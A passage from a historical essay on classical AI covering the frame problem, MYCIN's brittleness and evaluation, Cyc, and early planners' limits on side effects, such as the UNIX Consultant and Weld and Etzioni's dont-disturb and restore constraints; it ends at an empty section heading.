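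A fact f that holds in situation s still holds after event e unless that combination of fact, event and situation is abnormal. Known exceptions are added, such as that going to sleep is abnormal with respect to being awake. Circumscribing the abnormality predicate AB then keeps abnormalities to a minimum, so that everything without a reason to change should stay as it was.

Hanks and McDermott (1986), both at Yale University, tested this on a small example in *Default Reasoning, Nonmonotonic Logics, and the Frame Problem*. McDermott had helped to invent one of the nonmonotonic logics. In the example, someone loads a gun, waits and then shoots a man who is alive at the start. Under the axioms, loading makes the gun loaded, and shooting someone with a loaded gun kills him and is abnormal with respect to his staying alive. Facts persist unless an action is abnormal with respect to them. Nothing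 is supposed to happen during the wait.

Anyone who reads this concludes that the man dies. But two versions of events satisfy the axioms with as little abnormality as possible.

| | Intended version | Unintended version |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | man alive | man alive |
| After loading | man alive, gun loaded | man alive, gun loaded |
| After waiting | man alive, gun loaded | man alive, gun not loaded |
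| After shooting | man dead | man alive |
| The one abnormality | shooting ends his being alive | waiting ends the gun's being loaded |

In the unintended version, the gun somehow becomes unloaded during the wait. This is absurd, but it replaces the abnormality of the shooting with an earlier one. Every version has at least one abnormality, and neither of these two versions' abnormalities include the other's, so both are minimal. Circumscription supports only conclusions that are true in every minimal version, so it can't establish whether the man is dead. Hanks and McDermott showed that the same thing happens in McDermott's own logic and in the default logic of Raymond Reiter, a logician at the University of Toronto.

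Minimising change fails because it ignores time. If we reason forwards from the start, we assume that the gun stays loaded and must conclude that the man dies. But we can also start by assuming that the man stays alive, and reason backwards that the gun can't have been loaded. People prefer the version in which abnormalities happen as late as possible, which Yoav Shoham called chronologically minimal, but none of the three logics could express that preference.

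Reiter saw default reasoning as choosing one coherent set of conclusions and working within it until new information forces a change. A robot that chose the wrong set here could conclude that the wait had unloaded the gun and then shoot the man, even though its goal was to keep him alive.

Shoham designed a new logic with the right preference built in, and Vladimir Lifschitz extended circumscription so that it could give earlier abnormalities priority over later ones. Hanks and McDermott weren't satisfied with this sort of repair, because circumscription was supposed to be a simple, general addition to logic that would yield the right conclusions by itself. Now somebody had to work out the right conclusions for each kind of problem and then find an axiom that produced them. Hanks and McDermott called such axioms "hopefully harmless decorations".

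In *Notes on "Temporal Reasoning and Default Logics"* (1986), a response to Hanks and McDermott's longer report, McCarthy agreed that the problem was important but was surprised by such general pessimism on so little evidence. He thought that all three logics might handle the problem with revised axioms, for example ones that treated causes as objects. He argued that showing logic to be inadequate would require finding a general property of the reasoning that no logical system could have.

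Later work supports McCarthy's view that a solution was possible. Vo and Foo describe how Andrew Baker made circumscription give the right answer in 1989 by changing which parts of the theory could vary during minimisation. Lifschitz recounts in *The Dramatic True Story of the Frame Default* that Reiter's default rule for persistence remained "untested and suspect" for years, until advances in logic programming and satisfiability solvers made it the basis of important applications. Research continues on answer set programs, which descend from this work. The publication list of UTCS Artificial Intelligence, at the University of Texas, includes papers from 2025 and 2026 on automated reasoning about them.

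But Hanks and McDermott were also right that the logic alone doesn't determine the conclusions. Baker's method needs extra axioms about which situations exist, and Vo and Foo conclude that each domain needs its own policy for what to minimise. One repair of default logic blocked reasoning backwards in time, which rules out the gun becoming unloaded for no reason. However, someone who finds the gun unloaded after the wait has to reason backwards to explain it.

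### One axiom for each fluent

In 1991 Reiter published a solution that needs no nonmonotonic logic. Bacchus, Halpern and Levesque explain it with the fluent Broken in *Reasoning about Noisy Sensors and Effectors in the Situation Calculus*. In their example, three kinds of action affect whether an object x is broken. Dropping x breaks it if it is fragile, exploding a bomb breaks it if it is next to the bomb, and repairing x makes it whole again.

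The method begins by collecting all the ways in which an action a can make x broken:

Breaks(a, x, s) = (a is dropping x, and x is fragile in s) or (a is exploding a bomb that is next to x in s)

It does the same for the ways in which x can stop being broken, and here there is only one:

Mends(a, x) = (a is repairing x)

The effect axioms guarantee that these actions have these effects, but they leave open whether something else could break or mend x too. Reiter closed the gap with a completeness assumption, that the author has listed every way the fluent can change. If x is intact before an action and broken afterwards, the action must be one that breaks it. The result is the successor state axiom for Broken, which applies to every action that is possible in s:

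Broken(x, result(a, s)) ↔ Breaks(a, x, s) ∨ (Broken(x, s) ∧ ¬Mends(a, x))

In other words, x is broken after an action if and only if the action broke it, or it was already broken and the action didn't mend it. If a is opening a door, which neither breaks nor mends x, the right-hand side reduces to Broken(x, s), so x is broken afterwards if and only if it was broken before. The same formula gives the frame axiom for every other irrelevant action. The program also needs axioms stating that actions with different names are different. Without them, it couldn't rule out that opening a door is a way of repairing x.

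Each fluent needs one such axiom, so the domain with 20 actions and 100 fluents needs 100 of them instead of about 2,000 frame axioms. It also needs 20 axioms for when each action is possible, which either approach requires. Adding an action that changes three fluents means revising three axioms instead of writing about 97 new frame axioms.

According to Vo and Foo, Reiter combined Edwin Pednault's systematic way of generating frame axioms with an idea from Andrew Haas and Lenhart Schubert, who had written axioms about which actions could explain a given change. *Explanation Closure, Action Closure* gives the example of a wall that changes colour if and only if someone paints or wallpapers it. Bacchus and colleagues report that GOLOG, a programming language based on Reiter's approach, was used to run a mail-delivery program on two different robots.

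The completeness assumption is the method's main weakness. If the author forgets that boiling water can crack a glass, the axiom for Broken implies that a glass will survive boiling water. The original effect axioms would not have implied either outcome. An author who later notices the omission has to rewrite the axiom, because in classical logic adding a fact can't remove the false conclusion.

Reiter's basic method also assumes no general laws linking fluents, since such laws produce indirect effects that the effect axioms don't list. Later work relaxed this assumption by building some kinds of law into the axioms. For example, the axiom for the spoon's location can include moving the cup while the spoon is in it. Bacchus and colleagues extended the method to unreliable actions, such as when a robot tries to move 0.7 metres but moves 0.8. *A Framework for Decision-Theoretic Planning I*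 (Poole, 2013) added probabilities differently. A robot carrying a key still has it after an unrelated action unless the robot accidentally drops it, and the model includes the probability of that happening.

The qualification problem has proved harder. Vo and Foo note that classical solutions to the frame problem ignore it by assuming that actions always succeed. McCarthy had conjectured that a good solution to the qualification problem might also solve the frame problem, but research mostly started from the frame problem instead, and his own attempt at the qualification problem in 1986 had almost the same flaw that Hanks and McDermott had found. Vo and Foo also argue that an exception can apply to a single effect of an action, so it isn't enough to ask whether the action is possible. If the victim of a shooting is wearing a bulletproof jacket, he survives, but the gun still makes a noise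 and uses up a bullet.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the technical frame problem "more-or-less solved". That seems fair for domains whose author can list the fluents and the causes of each change. But listing them does not necessarily make the goals any better, and a complete set of successor state axioms would not stop the table-clearing robot from pushing the dishes off. There is a separate dispute over whether avoiding such side effects is another form of the frame problem.

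### Dennett's robots and Fodor's question

Philosophers understood the frame problem more broadly. Daniel Dennett's 1984 essay "Cognitive Wheels" made the point with a story about three robots. The first, R1, learns that its spare battery is in a room with a time bomb. It finds the battery on a wagon and pulls the wagon out of the room. R1 has in its memory the fact that the bomb is on the wagon too, but it hasn't worked out that pulling the wagon will bring the bomb along, and the bomb explodes.

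The designers then build R1D1, which deduces the side effects of its plans before it acts. It proves that pulling out the wagon won't change the colour of the walls, and the bomb goes off while it is working on a proof about how many times the wheels will turn. The last robot, R2D1, is supposed to distinguish relevant implications from irrelevant ones. It sits outside the room, adding thousands of implications to a list of things to ignore, until the bomb goes off.

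The logicists' methods deal with much of this. R1 has a ramification problem, because the bomb moves with the wagon as the spoon moves with the cup. A law that things on a wagon move with it would let R1 predict where the bomb will go. R1D1 wastes its time proving that things don't change. Most symbolic programs avoid this with what McDermott called the "sleeping dog" strategy, updating the facts an action changes and leaving the rest of the memory alone.

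R2D1's problem is harder, because it has to decide which of many true implications matter. Jerry Fodor, who made this problem central to his argument, asked in *The Modularity of Mind* (1983) how a robot's program could determine which beliefs to re-evaluate once the robot has begun to act. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains his view, anything could turn out to be relevant, just as any fact might bear on a scientific theory. Fodor called this "Hamlet's problem: when to stop thinking". Relevance also depends on the task. When a robot takes out a cup, the relevant change is that it can now fill the cup if its job is to make tea, or that the shelf is now clear if its job is to clean the cupboard. Rules for what is relevant in each context then need further rules for recognising the context, and Hubert Dreyfus made this regress part of his case against symbolic AI.

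The logicists replied that this is a different problem. Patrick Hayes, who had helped name the frame problem, said so in his 1987 essay "What the Frame Problem Is and Isn't". For Hayes, the frame problem is how to write down the effects of actions without also writing down everything that stays the same. A successor state axiom does that, whether or not the program then runs the right queries. McDermott added that people also fail to foresee the consequences of their actions, as novice chess players do, so it is unreasonable to demand that a robot never miss one.

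Hayes was right about the original problem, and Fodor's question doesn't undermine Reiter's result. But McDermott's reply doesn't fully answer Fodor. A robot with limited time has to stop thinking at some point, and Fodor wanted to know how it could sensibly decide when. The designers of a program for a narrow domain have already made this decision by choosing what to represent, but a robot with anything like a person's range of tasks would have to make it for itself.

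Fodor also questioned the assumption that most things stay the same. He defined a "fridgeon" as any particle that exists while his fridge is switched on. Turning off the fridge then changes every particle in existence, since they all stop being fridgeons. The example shows that the law of inertia is plausible only with a sensible choice of properties, which in Reiter's method a person makes when writing the list of fluents. It isn't a technical obstacle, because logic can represent the change concisely.

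## The knowledge engineers' view: the machine knows too little beyond its rules

The logicists wanted general laws of change that would hold in any domain, but the builders of expert systems mostly did without them. They interviewed specialists, turned the answers into a few hundred rules, and found that this was enough for good advice in a narrow field. This work became known as knowledge engineering. When one of these programs failed, its builders usually concluded that it needed more knowledge, either about the field or about the ordinary world. MYCIN, a program that gave advice on antibiotics, is a good case for judging that view because its builders tested it against physicians and later wrote frankly about its faults.

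### From a laboratory result to a prescription

In *Details of the Consultation System*, Shortliffe describes how MYCIN, the program he designed, started every consultation from a single goal rule. Under this rule, if some organism requires treatment and MYCIN has also considered organisms that haven't shown up in any current culture, it lists the drugs that may work against the organisms requiring treatment and chooses the best. Otherwise it tells the physician that the patient needs no treatment. MYCIN did everything else while working backwards from the rule's conditions to something it had to ask the physician, such as which part of the body a culture came from.

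One rule it might reach on the way applies to an organism that the laboratory hasn't identified. If the organism is Gram-negative (a result of a standard staining test), is rod-shaped and grows in the presence of oxygen, there is "strongly suggestive evidence" of strength 0.8 that it belongs to the Enterobacteriaceae, the family that includes *E. coli*.

The 0.8 is a certainty factor, a number between −1 and 1 that a specialist attached to the rule. Physicians could attach such numbers to their answers too. In Shortliffe's example, the stain is certain (1.0), the rod shape fairly certain (0.8) and the growth in oxygen less so (0.6). All three conditions have to hold, so MYCIN takes the lowest figure, 0.6, and multiplies it by the rule's own 0.8 to get 0.48. If a second rule supports the same conclusion with strength Y, the program combines it with the existing strength X as

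X + Y(1 − X).

A second rule of strength 0.5 would therefore raise 0.48 to 0.74. Evidence can accumulate in this way without ever exceeding 1.

Once MYCIN had its list of likely organisms, other rules proposed drugs. For *Bacteroides*, one rule lists five, with clindamycin and chloramphenicol tied for first at 0.99 and tetracycline far lower at 0.28. Another rule excludes clindamycin and several other drugs if the patient has meningitis, which leaves chloramphenicol ranked first. Neither rule includes the reasons for its ranking or exclusions.

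### Ten cases of meningitis

MYCIN's builders had already tested it on blood infections, but the judges in that study knew which advice came from the computer. Yu, Fagan and colleagues therefore ran a blinded comparison, reported in *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice* (1979). A physician who didn't know MYCIN's methods chose ten difficult cases of infectious meningitis from a county hospital's records, including at least one each of the bacterial, viral, fungal and tuberculous forms. MYCIN, five members of Stanford's infectious disease faculty, a research fellow, a resident and a medical student each prescribed treatment for all ten cases from the same written summaries. The hospital's actual treatments made a tenth set of prescriptions.

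Eight specialists from other institutions then rated the 100 prescriptions without knowing who had written them or that a computer was involved. A prescription counted as acceptable if a judge thought it equivalent to his own recommendation or a reasonable alternative.

| Prescriber | Acceptable ratings, out of 80 | Cases where most judges accepted the prescription | Cases where the prescription missed a treatable organism |
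|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 52 (65%) | 7 | 0 |
| Highest-rated faculty member | 50 (62.5%) | 5 | 1 |
| Treatment actually given | 46 (57.5%) | 7 | 0 |
| Lowest-rated faculty member | 34 (42.5%) | 3 | 0 |
| Medical student | 24 (30%) | 1 | 3 |

The five faculty members averaged 55.5%. MYCIN's lead over the best of them was two ratings out of 80, so the study shows that the program performed at the level of good specialists but doesn't establish that it was better. The judges also disagreed a good deal with one another. In one of MYCIN's three "failures", four of the eight judges had prescribed penicillin, as MYCIN had, and the other four wanted to add a second drug.

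Yu and colleagues acknowledged that ten cases is a small number, but the choice of cases matters more than their number for judging brittleness. Every patient had infectious meningitis, the judges rated only the choice of drugs, and a person had already summarised each hospital record. The evaluation therefore didn't test whether MYCIN could detect a case outside its domain.

### Outside the field

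*Some Expert Systems Need Common Sense* (McCarthy, 1984) gives the example of a physician telling MYCIN that a patient has the cholera bacterium in his intestines. The program would "cheerfully recommend two weeks of tetracycline and nothing else." The drug would presumably kill the bacteria, but the patient would most likely have died of cholera long before. He urgently needs treatment for the diarrhoea, and MYCIN had no advice about that.

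McCarthy called programs like this brittle, meaning that they are hard to extend beyond their designers' intended scope and usually don't recognise their own limits. He traced the cholera advice to what MYCIN could represent. Its variables could stand for bacteria, symptoms, tests, sites of infection, antibiotics and treatments, but not for doctors, hospitals, illness or death, so it could not represent that the patient would die.

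Sometimes MYCIN's lack of knowledge was obvious. Legionnaires' disease was understood only after MYCIN was finished, so if a user entered the bacterium that causes it, the program replied "unrecognized response". This was inconvenient but safe, because the physician knew to look elsewhere. The cholera case was more dangerous because MYCIN recognised the organism and gave a confident answer.

McCarthy also told MYCIN that a culture from a male patient had come from amniotic fluid, the fluid around an unborn baby. *Major Lessons from This Work*, the last chapter of the MYCIN builders' book about the project, admits that the program accepted this even though it had a rule that male patients are not pregnant. The rule didn't help because MYCIN evidently had nothing that connected amniotic fluid with pregnancy.

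Douglas Lenat, an AI researcher who had worked at Stanford, made the same complaint as a joke in *Artificial Intelligence as Common Sense Knowledge*, a 1980s talk. He said MYCIN was better than most experts at identifying which kind of meningitis a patient had, but if you asked it to help with a broken bicycle, it would tell you which kind of meningitis the bicycle had. This is a caricature, not a test result, but it fairly describes a program that treats every case as part of its field.

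A program's rules can also fail to cover a case within its own field. Clancey recalled that a form of meningitis caused by the fungus *Coccidioides* once appeared unexpectedly in the San Francisco Bay Area. People normally caught it by visiting the San Joaquin Valley, but these patients hadn't been there, and freak winds had carried the organism to them. A physician who understands how the infection spreads can make sense of these cases, whereas MYCIN had only the usual associations between patients and organisms.

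How much this mattered in practice depended on the user. McCarthy thought that MYCIN did reasonably well without common sense, provided that the physician had some and understood the program's limitations. A physician with a cholera patient would presumably know to treat the diarrhoea. When he asked specialists whether the program should be sold to doctors, some said yes, as long as somebody kept it up to date, and others said it was nowhere near usable because it couldn't recognise its limits. Nobody found out who was right, because the builders stopped developing MYCIN's medical knowledge in 1978 and never tried the program on hospital wards. Their reasons had more to do with expensive computers and impatient physicians, who would have had to type answers to 50 or 60 questions per case, than with the program's lack of common sense.

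### Why the missing knowledge was so hard to add

A missing fact was easy to add once somebody had noticed it, but there were many and finding them was laborious. The MYCIN team concluded that getting knowledge out of specialists and into a usable form had become the critical bottleneck in building expert systems. After several years of work, MYCIN had about 450 rules and 1,000 further facts in tables. Specialists found it much easier to correct a program's mistake in a particular case than to say in general what they knew, so the rules improved one failure at a time. The team had no method for reconciling specialists' different concepts and appointed one person as "czar" of the knowledge base. Attempts to let experts write rules without a knowledge engineer largely failed.

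Lenat argued that the bottleneck and the brittleness had the same cause, which was that programs lacked everyday knowledge. For example, a medical program might have the rule that if a doctor asks a patient whether he has some problem and he says yes, then he has it. Sooner or later a patient lies, perhaps about insanity in the family, and the program reaches a wrong diagnosis. Someone traces the error and adds an exception for things a patient might lie about. Another failure leads to another exception. None of these exceptions is really medical. The expert left them out because everyone knows that people sometimes lie, but the program lacked even that knowledge.

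This is the qualification problem McCarthy illustrated with the river puzzle, but as a maintenance problem. McCarthy wanted a form of reasoning that would let a program assume there were no obstacles, while Lenat wanted to give the program enough facts about the world to work out for itself what the obstacles might be.

### Writing down the reasons

Clancey proposed a smaller remedy, which was to record the reasons and strategy that MYCIN's rules left unstated. For example, MYCIN had a rule against giving tetracycline to young children, but the rule did not include the reason, which is that the drug can stain their teeth. The strategy was only implicit in the order of the rules' clauses.

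Clancey made some progress with this. A demonstration program explained each of MYCIN's 40 diagnostic rules for bacterial meningitis as a step in a general story of infection, in which an organism enters the body, travels to a site, multiplies and causes symptoms. For example, it explained the rule linking alcoholism to one kind of meningitis by the facts that alcoholism lets organisms from the mouth and throat into the lungs and weakens the patient's resistance. He also rebuilt MYCIN as NEOMYCIN, which kept medical facts apart from strategy. One of its strategic rules, to pursue unusual causes if there are any, can apply to any disease. Untangling the old rules took many hours with the people who had written them.

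William Swartout, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, took the opposite approach. His 1983 system, XPLAIN, generated a program that gave advice on the heart drug digitalis. It built the program from a causal description of the body and general principles of treatment, and kept a record of how it did so. The program could then explain that it lowered the dose for a patient with high blood calcium because calcium and digitalis both make the same dangerous heart rhythm more likely.

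Both projects produced better explanations for people to read, but neither produced a program that could decide when to break a rule, as a physician who knows the reason for the rule can. Clancey's demonstration program only printed the reasons. There is also no natural place to stop recording reasons. Clancey noted that the explanation of the tetracycline rule soon gets into the theory of chemical bonding.

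Ten years later, in *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"*, Clancey (1993) gave up the idea that a justification is an objective record of why a rule is correct. People can produce any number of reasons for or against a rule as circumstances change, so he thought it more useful to record what had been wrong with the previous version. He had also come to see that if a rule spells out when it applies, the program needs more information about each case and may not use the rule in situations where it would have been useful but which its author didn't list. In hindsight, he would have given MYCIN to medical students and challenged them to find cases that defeated it. That would have shown its users where the program failed, though it wouldn't have made it less brittle.

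### Cyc

Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd (1985), in *CYC*, proposed the largest remedy anyone attempted. They worked at the Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation, a research consortium in Austin, Texas, and planned to spend ten years writing down by hand the knowledge that expert systems lacked. They had considered programs that would learn this knowledge or read it in books, but decades of work had convinced them that neither approach would achieve much unless the programs already had a large stock of knowledge.

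Lenat's team wanted the facts that encyclopedia writers take for granted more than the facts they include. The team worked through sample articles from a one-volume encyclopedia and asked what the writer of each sentence had assumed the reader knew. Lenat's example is a pair of sentences saying that Napoleon died on St Helena and that the news saddened Wellington. Anyone can tell from these that Wellington outlived Napoleon, but to infer it a program needs the facts that people live for one continuous stretch of time and must be alive to be saddened.

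With enough such facts, a program should no longer need a separate entry for each exception to a rule. In the case of the lying patient, it would store the facts that a doctor's question is a kind of communication and that communication works only if each person understands the other and wants to tell the truth. It can then list ways the diagnostic rule could fail by denying these conditions one at a time. Lenat reported that a small example produced about half a dozen, including that the patient lied and that the doctor misunderstood him. It also produced some silly ones, such as that the doctor wasn't a doctor.

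When the program had no suitable general fact, it was to fall back on analogy. If it already contained the idea of medical treatment as warfare and a rule about using infiltrators to undermine an enemy from within, it could suggest that a medical version of the rule might be useful. Analogy would also speed up data entry. Lenat said the team took about four hours to describe medical professions and then nine minutes to describe educational ones, because they could copy the first description and change patients into students.

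Lenat estimated that common sense came to about half a million facts and would take 250 person-years to record, or roughly eight facts per person each working day. After a decade of this work, the project could return to learning and language, which would then have those facts to build on.

Cyc grew far beyond this. In *Cyc is a revolutionary AI platform* (2021), Cycorp, the company that took over the project, reports 35 years of work and tens of millions of rules. Yuxi Liu's 2025 history of the project, written after Lenat's death in 2023, estimates that it took about 2,000 person-years and $200 million in total.

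Cyc showed that people can write down common sense on a very large scale in a form that a program can reason with, and Cycorp has sold systems based on it. Hand entry was supposed to be temporary, but in 2021 Cycorp still described a large team "painstakingly" identifying rules and putting them into logic, so the project had not removed the bottleneck it was meant to. The original estimate was also too low by a factor of at least twenty, if a rule in 2021 is comparable to a fact in the 1980s, and there is no obvious point at which a collection of common sense would be complete. Most researchers who want a program with common sense now use language models, which acquire it from text.

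### Missing knowledge or a missing objective?

*Common Sense Reasoning*, a paper about Cyc, says that expert systems have "no understanding of what they are for", but blames their brittleness mainly on a lack of common sense. That explanation is right for some of the failures. MYCIN accepted amniotic fluid from a man because it lacked a fact, and a better goal would not have helped, either there or in the case of the fungus on the wind.

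The cholera case is different because it needs both corrections, more knowledge and a different goal. If MYCIN had been given every known fact about the disease, including that it kills by draining the body of fluid, the goal rule would still have directed it to find organisms that need treatment and drugs that work against them. Tetracycline works against cholera, so MYCIN would have given the same advice without using the fact about fluid. If its goal had instead been to keep the patient alive, but it had lacked that fact, it would have had no reason to conclude that tetracycline was not enough. McCarthy's point about what MYCIN could represent explains why the two corrections go together. Its builders couldn't have written a goal about survival in a vocabulary with no word for death, just as nobody can specify that a planner should keep the dishes whole if its domain model has no fluent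 for breakage.

The tetracycline rule is closer to a pure failure to specify the objective. Its author weighed a risk to the teeth against the drug's benefits, for an ordinary child with an ordinary infection and other drugs available, but wrote down only the resulting rule, without the purpose it serves. Adding facts about bones and teeth explains the rule but doesn't establish how to weigh teeth against a life. Somebody has to state that value judgement, or the program needs another source of information about what people would prefer.

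MYCIN's builders eventually recognised that values had got into their program. They had introduced certainty factors as measures of evidence, but *Major Lessons from This Work* conceded that each number mixed the strength of the evidence with how harmful a mistake would be. A specialist might give a high figure to an unlikely infection because it was dangerous to leave untreated. The builders now thought it more appropriate to read the numbers as measures of importance. Separating likelihood from harm would have been better in theory, but the specialists weren't willing or able to be that precise. MYCIN therefore contained part of an objective, but it was spread over several hundred numbers, so a hospital that wanted to be more cautious about side effects could not have changed it in one place.

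### Stating safety as knowledge

John Fox, who led a group at the Imperial Cancer Research Fund in London, wanted to make at least one part of an expert system's objective explicit. He distinguished a system's soundness from its safety. A system is sound if its knowledge is correct and its reasoning valid, but a sound system can still give dangerous advice because its conclusions may not cover everything that matters to the patient. Fox therefore argued that medical systems should contain explicit knowledge about hazards and check their recommendations against it. He and Subrata Das developed the idea at length in their book *Safe and Sound* (2000).

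Some of the principles came from his colleague Peter Hammond and others, who studied written protocols for treating cancer and looked for the general reasons behind particular warnings. They found, for instance, that many warnings serve to prevent an expected harmful side effect, or to rule out a second treatment that would make the first one's side effect worse. The cancer drug cisplatin can damage the kidneys, and so can the antibiotic gentamicin. An ordinary rule base needs a separate rule against combining them, and another for every similar pair. If the general principle is written in logic, a program needs only the facts about what each drug does to the kidneys, and it can flag a combination that no specialist had thought to prohibit.

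This goes further than Clancey's recorded reasons, because the program acts on the principle as well as displaying it. Fox's group also developed PROforma, a language for writing clinical guidelines that computers can carry out, and used it in several decision-support systems. But the principles apply only to hazards in the knowledge base. A principle that requires the program to anticipate harm would have saved the cholera patient only if somebody had entered what cholera does to the body. And a principle against harmful side effects supports the tetracycline rule in every case, including the one where the physician ought to break it, unless somebody has entered how much stained teeth should count against a child's life.

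## The planners' first answer: limits on what a plan may disturb

John Fox wanted medical programs to check their advice against stated principles about harm. Planning researchers came to a similar idea while working on how to advise people about computer commands. In the early 1980s, Robert Wilensky's group at the University of California, Berkeley, was building the UNIX Consultant (UC), a program that answered beginners' questions about the Unix operating system in ordinary English.

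An article about the project in the June 1984 *Communications of the ACM* used a short dialogue to show why such a program needs common sense. A user says he is trying to get more disk space, and a "naive interface" tells him to type "rm *", which would delete all his files. Lyons (1984) posted these two lines to a Unix mailing list under the heading *be glad your version doesn't do this*, apparently taking them for real output. A day later Arens (1984), who co-wrote the article, replied by quoting the surrounding paragraphs, which made clear that the dialogue was hypothetical. Typing "rm *" would fulfil the literal request, but to prefer a better answer, such as deleting only the files he doesn't need or asking the system manager for more storage, a program has to infer that the user has goals he hasn't mentioned.

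### Goals that nobody states

Wilensky (1981), in *A Model for Planning in Everyday Situations*, had already argued that everyday planning is mostly easy for each goal taken separately, and becomes difficult because goals interact. Someone who needs nails and a hammer can get either by going to the hardware store and coming home. Making two separate trips would be silly, but most planning programs couldn't detect this.

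Goals can also conflict. In one of Wilensky's examples, John is about to go outside for his newspaper when he notices that it is raining. Wilensky's planner would handle this by projection, which means simulating a proposed plan and checking the result for anything undesirable. The simulation shows John getting wet. The planner then adds the goal of staying dry, which nobody gave it, based on this prediction and a general preference against getting wet. The naive interface lacks this step, since it compares the state after "rm *" only with the request.

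Wilensky treated the conflict as a further problem for the planner to solve. The planner first looks for a ready-made solution, such as a raincoat. If John can't find his raincoat, it looks for another plan, such as sending the dog, or listening to the radio if he wanted the paper only for the news. It can also try to change the circumstances causing the conflict, as a sick man does by asking his boss to postpone a meeting. If nothing works, it abandons the less valuable goal or achieves only part of it, as John does if he runs through the rain. This last step requires a way to compare the value of a newspaper with that of dry clothes. Wilensky assumed that such comparisons were possible but didn't claim to have worked out how to make them.

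Marc Luria built UC's planner, KIP, and worked out how it could detect conflicts with unstated goals. His 1987 paper *Expressing Concern* distinguishes goals from interests. An interest is a general state of affairs that the program assumes the user cares about, such as keeping the contents of his files. KIP adds a goal, such as keeping the contents of a particular file, only when a plan threatens an interest. The user therefore doesn't have to list every file he wants to keep before asking a question.

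Earlier planners couldn't have done this. STRIPS detected a conflict when one step of a plan undid something that another step needed. NOAH, a 1970s planner, checked for such conflicts separately from the rest of its planning, but it still compared the steps of a plan only with one another. Deleting a user's thesis to free disk space doesn't interfere with any other step in the plan, so neither program would have detected a problem.

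Luria thought it would take too long to compare every effect of a plan with everything a user might want. He pointed out that human consultants consider only a few ways a plan might go wrong, so KIP stored "concerns", each linking a plan to a likely failure or to an interest the plan might harm. Each concern had a degree from one to ten. For conflicts with an interest, the degree depended on how likely the harmful effect was, how likely the user was to care about it, and how much it would matter. KIP ignored minor concerns and tried to repair or replace a plan that raised a serious one. For concerns in between, it usually gave the user the plan with a warning. For example, if someone asked how to rename the file *paul* as *mary*, UC supplied the command and added that any existing file called *mary* would be deleted.

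*The Berkeley UNIX Consultant Project*, a long report published in 1988 by Wilensky, Chin and colleagues, shows how UC answered the disk space question by then: "Use rm. However, any file that is removed cannot be recovered." Deleting files was the only plan KIP could find, but the program detected that it would probably conflict with the user's interest in keeping them. The report suggests that this warning would be out of place if the user had asked how to delete a file, because he would then want that effect.

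This was an improvement on "rm *", though the user still had to read the warning and choose which files to delete. That was reasonable for a program that only gave advice. Its warnings were also limited to the concerns Luria had written, which he drew from his own experience of Unix and conversations with other users in his research group. Concerns could apply to whole families of commands, but if nobody had thought of a danger, UC would recommend the command without a warning.

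UC also had a few goals of its own that could override a request. When a user asked how to crash the system, its goal of helping him conflicted with its goal of preserving the system. Wilensky and colleagues had ranked the general motives behind UC's goals in a fixed order, with "staying alive" above consulting, so the program dropped the goal of helping. It didn't have to estimate how much harm a crash would do or how badly the user wanted one.

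### The road and the disk

In the early 1990s, researchers at the University of Washington were building softbots, software agents that acted by issuing computer commands instead of moving a robot's limbs. A softbot runs commands such as "rm", which deletes files, rather than just recommending them, so a warning to the user may come too late or not at all. Weld and Etzioni (1994), in *The First Law of Robotics (a call to arms)*, asked how a planner could keep such an agent from doing harm while it followed orders. The title comes from the science fiction of Isaac Asimov, whose robots must obey people unless an order conflicts with a higher law against injuring them.

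The paper opens with two scenarios. In one, a construction robot told to fill a pothole repairs it but leaves its steamroller, chunks of tar and an oil slick in the middle of a busy highway. In the other, a softbot told to reduce disk use below 90% deletes irreplaceable LaTeX files without first copying them to tape. Both agents achieve their stated goals. The road robot failed to clean up, but its owner can still send it back to do so, whereas nobody can recover the files.

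Weld and Etzioni considered several existing ways of preventing such results. They rejected giving the agent a utility function, mainly because it might then have to examine every possible plan to find the best one. Another option was to make the agent prove in a general logic of time that each action was harmless, but they thought this would also take far too much computation. A third was to build safe habits into an agent that reacts to its surroundings without planning, but designers would have to repeat this for every goal and for every user with a different idea of harm.

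They wanted something that fit into ordinary planning programs, so that the agent could accept the first plan that achieved its goal within certain limits. They proposed two kinds of limit, dont-disturb and restore.

### Dont-disturb and restore

Both kinds of constraint compare the world with how it was when the agent received its order. W₀ describes the world at that time, W₁ describes it after the first action, and so on up to Wₙ at the end of the plan. C is a logical sentence that may contain variables, and Cθ is C with particular objects in place of the variables. For example, if C is "f is compressed", Cθ could be "*report* is compressed".

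A plan satisfies dont-disturb(C) if, for every step j and every choice of objects θ,

if Cθ is true in W₀, then Cθ is true in Wⱼ.

If an instance of C is true at the start, no action may make it false, even temporarily. The rule doesn't cover instances that are false at the start. In the paper's example, C is that all of Al Gore's files are protected against reading by others. If one of them is already readable, the agent doesn't have to protect it, but it must not make any of the protected files readable.

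This is too strict for many purposes. An agent often has to open a drawer or uncompress a file to do its job, and what matters is that it puts things back afterwards. A plan satisfies restore(C) for a goal G if, for every θ,

if Cθ is true in W₀, then Cθ is true in Wₙ, or G implies that Cθ is false.

A restore constraint applies only to the final state. With restore(compressed(f)), an agent may uncompress files to search them but must compress them again before it finishes. If the user told it to uncompress *report*, the constraint doesn't apply to that file, because the goal requires *report* to be uncompressed at the end. The agent also doesn't have to compress files that were uncompressed when it started.

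Weld and Etzioni ranked dont-disturb above the goal and the goal above restore. If a softbot can free disk space only by breaking a dont-disturb constraint, it must refuse. If it can carry out an order only by leaving a file uncompressed, it should go ahead, because they thought a direct order mattered more than a general wish for tidiness. The formula for restore is slightly narrower than this ranking. It allows the file to stay uncompressed only if the goal logically implies that, not if every available plan merely happens to leave it that way. Their planning method follows the ranking and carries out the order even when tidying up is impossible.

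The choice of constraint matters a great deal when the robot clears a table. Suppose its owner writes dont-disturb(whole(d)), where d is any dish. Pushing the dishes off the table would break them, so the planner must reject that action and have the robot put them in the cupboard. If she writes restore(whole(d)) instead, the planner may still choose to push them off. It would then find no way to make the dishes whole again and leave the pieces on the floor. A restore constraint therefore suits changes the robot can reverse, such as opening a cupboard, but gives little protection against damage it can't undo.

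The highway example needs the weaker constraint, restore. The robot can hardly fill a pothole without blocking part of the road, so a dont-disturb constraint that the road stay clear would make it refuse the job. Under a restore constraint, it could block the road with the steamroller as long as it cleared the road afterwards.

### Checking an action before it enters the plan

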